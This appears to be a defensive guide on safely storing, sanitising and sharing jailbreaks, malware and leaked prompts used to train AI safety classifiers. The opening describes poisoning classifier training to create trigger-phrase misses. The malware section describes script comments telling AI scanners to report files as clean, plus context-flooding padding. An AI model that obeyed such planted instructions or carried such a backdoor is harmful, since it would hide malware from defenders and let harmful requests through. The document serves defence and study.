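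Jailbreak classifiers are vulnerable too. Peng and colleagues developed a method, which Anthropic has adopted in its safeguards, that uses a language model to turn each new jailbreak into several training examples. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked this method by planting instructions for that model inside working jailbreaks. Eighteen of these among 900 original jailbreaks were enough to poison about 1% of a 6,000-example training set.

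The poisoned classifier flagged up to 100% of harmless prompts in a format the attacker had chosen, such as multiple-choice questions. When the attack targeted a subject instead, the classifier flagged 47% of harmless questions about high-school biology and 98% of those about professional law, the lowest and highest rates among the subjects. Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of these prompts. Another version of the attack made the classifier miss 96% of harmful requests that included a chosen phrase.

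Huang and colleagues tried two defences. A language model that screened each jailbreak first missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones, so a team that screens this way loses a few genuine examples. Using a generating model trained to resist planted instructions worked better, and reduced false positives on the law questions from 98% to zero. But the attacks used fixed wording, and an attacker who adapted to the defence would probably do better. Protecting the generating model also isn't enough, because the attack worked when the researchers put poisoned examples straight into the training set.

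A team can also limit how many examples it accepts from one source, and compare each retrained classifier with the previous version on trusted data. It should compare them separately for each subject and format, since a targeted attack hardly changes the average result. These checks delay the response to a new jailbreak, and a limit per account won't stop someone who has many accounts.

### Malware can carry instructions for AI tools

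In August 2026, the security company ESET reported that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put a request for help making a nuclear weapon in a comment in a malicious script, where it has no effect when the script runs. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), the aim was to make an AI system focus on the sensitive phrase and stop analysing the rest of the script. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* explains that the group used the script, which was designed to download and install more malware, in an attack on a target in Ukraine. There is no public evidence that the comment stopped any scanner.

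Other attackers had already tried a similar trick. In June, *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) described it in a campaign that spread through malicious software packages. Researchers studying the same campaign found instructions for any AI model reading the file to report it as clean. The main file of another package repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before it reached the malicious code.

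These tricks can also poison a training set if a team uses a language model to label what it collects. If the labelling program treats a refusal as "nothing found", it will label the malware harmless. The program should instead pass refusals to a conventional detector or a person. It could also remove comments before the model reads the code, although comments sometimes help analysts work out who wrote the code. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's AI work, recommends combining AI with older methods such as sandboxes and behavioural analysis, some of which may be cheaper and more reliable. This advice is sound, although ESET sells products that combine methods this way.

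### Stored artifacts can leak through outside services

A team should keep live malware on machines that can't reach the internet or the company's main network, usually in password-protected archives so that nobody runs it by accident. Jailbreak transcripts and leaked messages can't infect a computer, but the team should still encrypt them, let only named people read them, and log each access. These precautions take time and money, but they don't change the training data, so they don't make the defence less accurate.

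These precautions protect only the copies the team controls. If the team sends artifacts to an outside AI service to label or rewrite them, it also depends on that service's security.

The security company Dragos tested how well AI services protect what customers send them. It put decoy secrets, also called canary tokens, into about two million prompts, according to *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. If someone used a decoy, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read.

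Between July and November 2026, attackers stole data from three companies that host AI models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers tried some of the keys within hours. The hosts were also handling real customers' requests during these periods, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

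Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, who can read and keep the prompts by switching on logging. Some of the resellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One Chinese AI lab's systems also opened the links in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", settings that are supposed to limit what a provider keeps.

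An opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt containing it. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said in a notice that an automatic security system had extracted links from some requests and visited them. It has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed were affected, and says it found no sign that the prompts it checked had reached third parties.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model hosts, removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

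The test can't detect anyone who read a prompt and left the decoys alone, so it may have missed other leaks. A team also can't use it to judge how risky its own provider is, because Dragos hasn't named the breached hosts. But the test does show that a zero-retention setting is not enough to protect prompts, since some of the stolen requests had one. An intruder who is already inside the system can copy a prompt as it arrives.

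Running the model on the team's own machines is safer for sensitive artifacts. This is easy with a small classifier such as SusFactor, which Silverstein and colleagues report takes between 61 and 322 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop processor. Generating good synthetic attacks takes a much larger model, and the best open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this purpose costs $6,950. A team can also plant decoys in its own archive, as long as it keeps them out of the training set.

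The longer a team keeps an artifact, the more chances attackers have to steal it. The team can check whether the classifier still needs its oldest batch of attacks by retraining without it and testing on both old and new attacks. If the miss rate stays the same, the team can delete the batch, though the law may require deleting it sooner.

### What a trained model can reveal

Training can store parts of an artifact in the model. A language model learns to predict the next token, and for an unusual string such as a phone number, it may do this best by memorising the string. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed this with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. From a large amount of generated text, they picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. Repetition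 makes memorisation more likely, which is a reason for caution when a team generates many variants of one real transcript.

A small classifier such as SusFactor can't reproduce a message from its training set, but membership inference could still reveal that the message was in the set. This matters if, for example, a message's presence there suggests that a company flagged someone's chat as a cyberattack.

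Generative guards carry more risk. They are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or answer is safe, and some also write out their reasoning. Training that rewards only the verdict does little to make the guard memorise the prompt. But if the example explanations quote from the prompts, the guard learns to reproduce the quoted text. The risk is greatest if the developer publishes the model's weights, since anyone can then make it generate as much text as they like.

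### Removing personal details before training

Redaction deletes or replaces details such as names and addresses. Silverstein and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio tool to remove these automatically from SusFactor's training data. They didn't train a version on the original text, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. It is probably small for most attacks, but some jailbreaks ask a model to play a named character, and the tool may have removed those names. They redacted the whole training set, which was sensible because if they had redacted only the attacks, the classifier could have learned to treat redactions as a sign of an attack.

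Redaction tools also miss some personal details. If a tool finds 95% of them and a conversation contains ten, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding them all, assuming its mistakes are independent. A reader may still recognise someone from their story even when every name is gone.

Feature extraction replaces the artifact with measurements of it. Malware detectors can work well this way, as EMBER2024 showed, but text is harder to disguise. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Longer texts are harder to recover, but a team shouldn't treat embeddings of private messages as anonymous.

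Paraphrasing hides a person's writing style as well as some details. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) used language models to rewrite film reviews. A classifier could still tell whether a review was favourable as well from ChatGPT's version as from the original. An attacker's F1 score for identifying the author fell by 46%, but only by 26% when the attacker had adapted to paraphrased text. Paraphrasing would work much less well for jailbreaks that depend on exact wording, such as GCG suffixes. Rewriting a suffix changes the string that the search optimised, so the classifier would lose the pattern it needs to learn.

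Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be training sets that differ in one example, *M* the training procedure, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ,

where δ is a very small number and a lower ε means more privacy. To achieve this, the training program limits the size of the adjustment that each example can cause, then adds random noise.

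Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) measured how differential privacy affects accuracy in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of RoBERTa-Large, a model somewhat smaller than SusFactor, fell from 90.2% to 87.8% with ε at 6.7. The loss is modest, but the privacy guarantee is weak. Ignoring δ, an attacker's odds that an example was in the training set can rise by a factor of up to *e*^6.7, or about 800. With ε at 1, the factor would be at most 2.7, which would take an attacker from even odds to a probability of 73%.

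The loss would probably be larger for a jailbreak classifier. Yu and colleagues had nearly 400,000 training examples, and noise does more damage when there are fewer. A team also wants its classifier to learn from new jailbreaks seen only once or twice, but differential privacy is designed to limit any single example's influence. Differential privacy therefore suits large collections of ordinary chats better than small collections of attacks.

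### Sharing with people who will take care of it

Publishing a dataset is hard to undo, and the publisher may not know what is in it. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. One credential gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Ayrey's company sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming findings, but it did test whether the credentials worked. A team should scan for secrets before sharing anything, but should not test credentials it has no permission to use.

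The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge, shares its data only under a legal agreement. Its CrimeBB collection had more than 48 million posts from underground forums when Pastrana, Thomas and colleagues described it in *CrimeBB* (2018). Academic researchers can use it under terms designed to prevent misuse and keep research ethical. Sharing data this way is much better than posting the forums' databases online, because the centre knows who has a copy and can hold them to the terms. But vetting takes time, and an agreement for academics doesn't help a company that wants to train a product.

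For faster exchanges, security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for marking how far recipients may share something. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | People in the organisation, and its clients, who need it |
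| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol covers who may see shared material, not how they may use it, so an amber label on a jailbreak doesn't determine whether the recipient may train a classifier on it. The sender should state separately whether training is allowed and when the material must be deleted. The labels also aren't legally binding by themselves, so they work best among people who already trust each other or have signed a contract.

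AI developers can share the attacks they find through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A new jailbreak would count as a vulnerability. The forum doesn't appear to have published how many jailbreaks its members share or whether sharing them improves the members' classifiers.

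Sharing a working jailbreak is risky because it may also work on other companies' models. A developer can reduce this risk by describing the technique without including the prompt, but the recipient then has to recreate the attack and may get it wrong. Shared feeds can also spread poisoned examples to every company that trains on them, so recipients should check what they receive as carefully as what they collect themselves, even if they trust the sender.

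### Deleting every copy

By the time a team deletes an artifact, there may be copies in backups, paraphrases in the synthetic data, and embeddings on laptops. The team therefore needs a record of where each batch went, including which other companies received it. It can also encrypt each batch with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the batch unreadable, including those in backups, but doesn't affect copies that have already been decrypted.

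For a small classifier that the team retrains every month, the simplest way to remove a deleted batch's influence is to train the next version without it and retire the old one. The team should also delete synthetic examples seeded from the batch if they still contain someone's details. It can keep a hash of each deleted malware file to recognise the file if another feed delivers it. Hashing is less safe for short messages, because someone could guess the text and check it against the hash.
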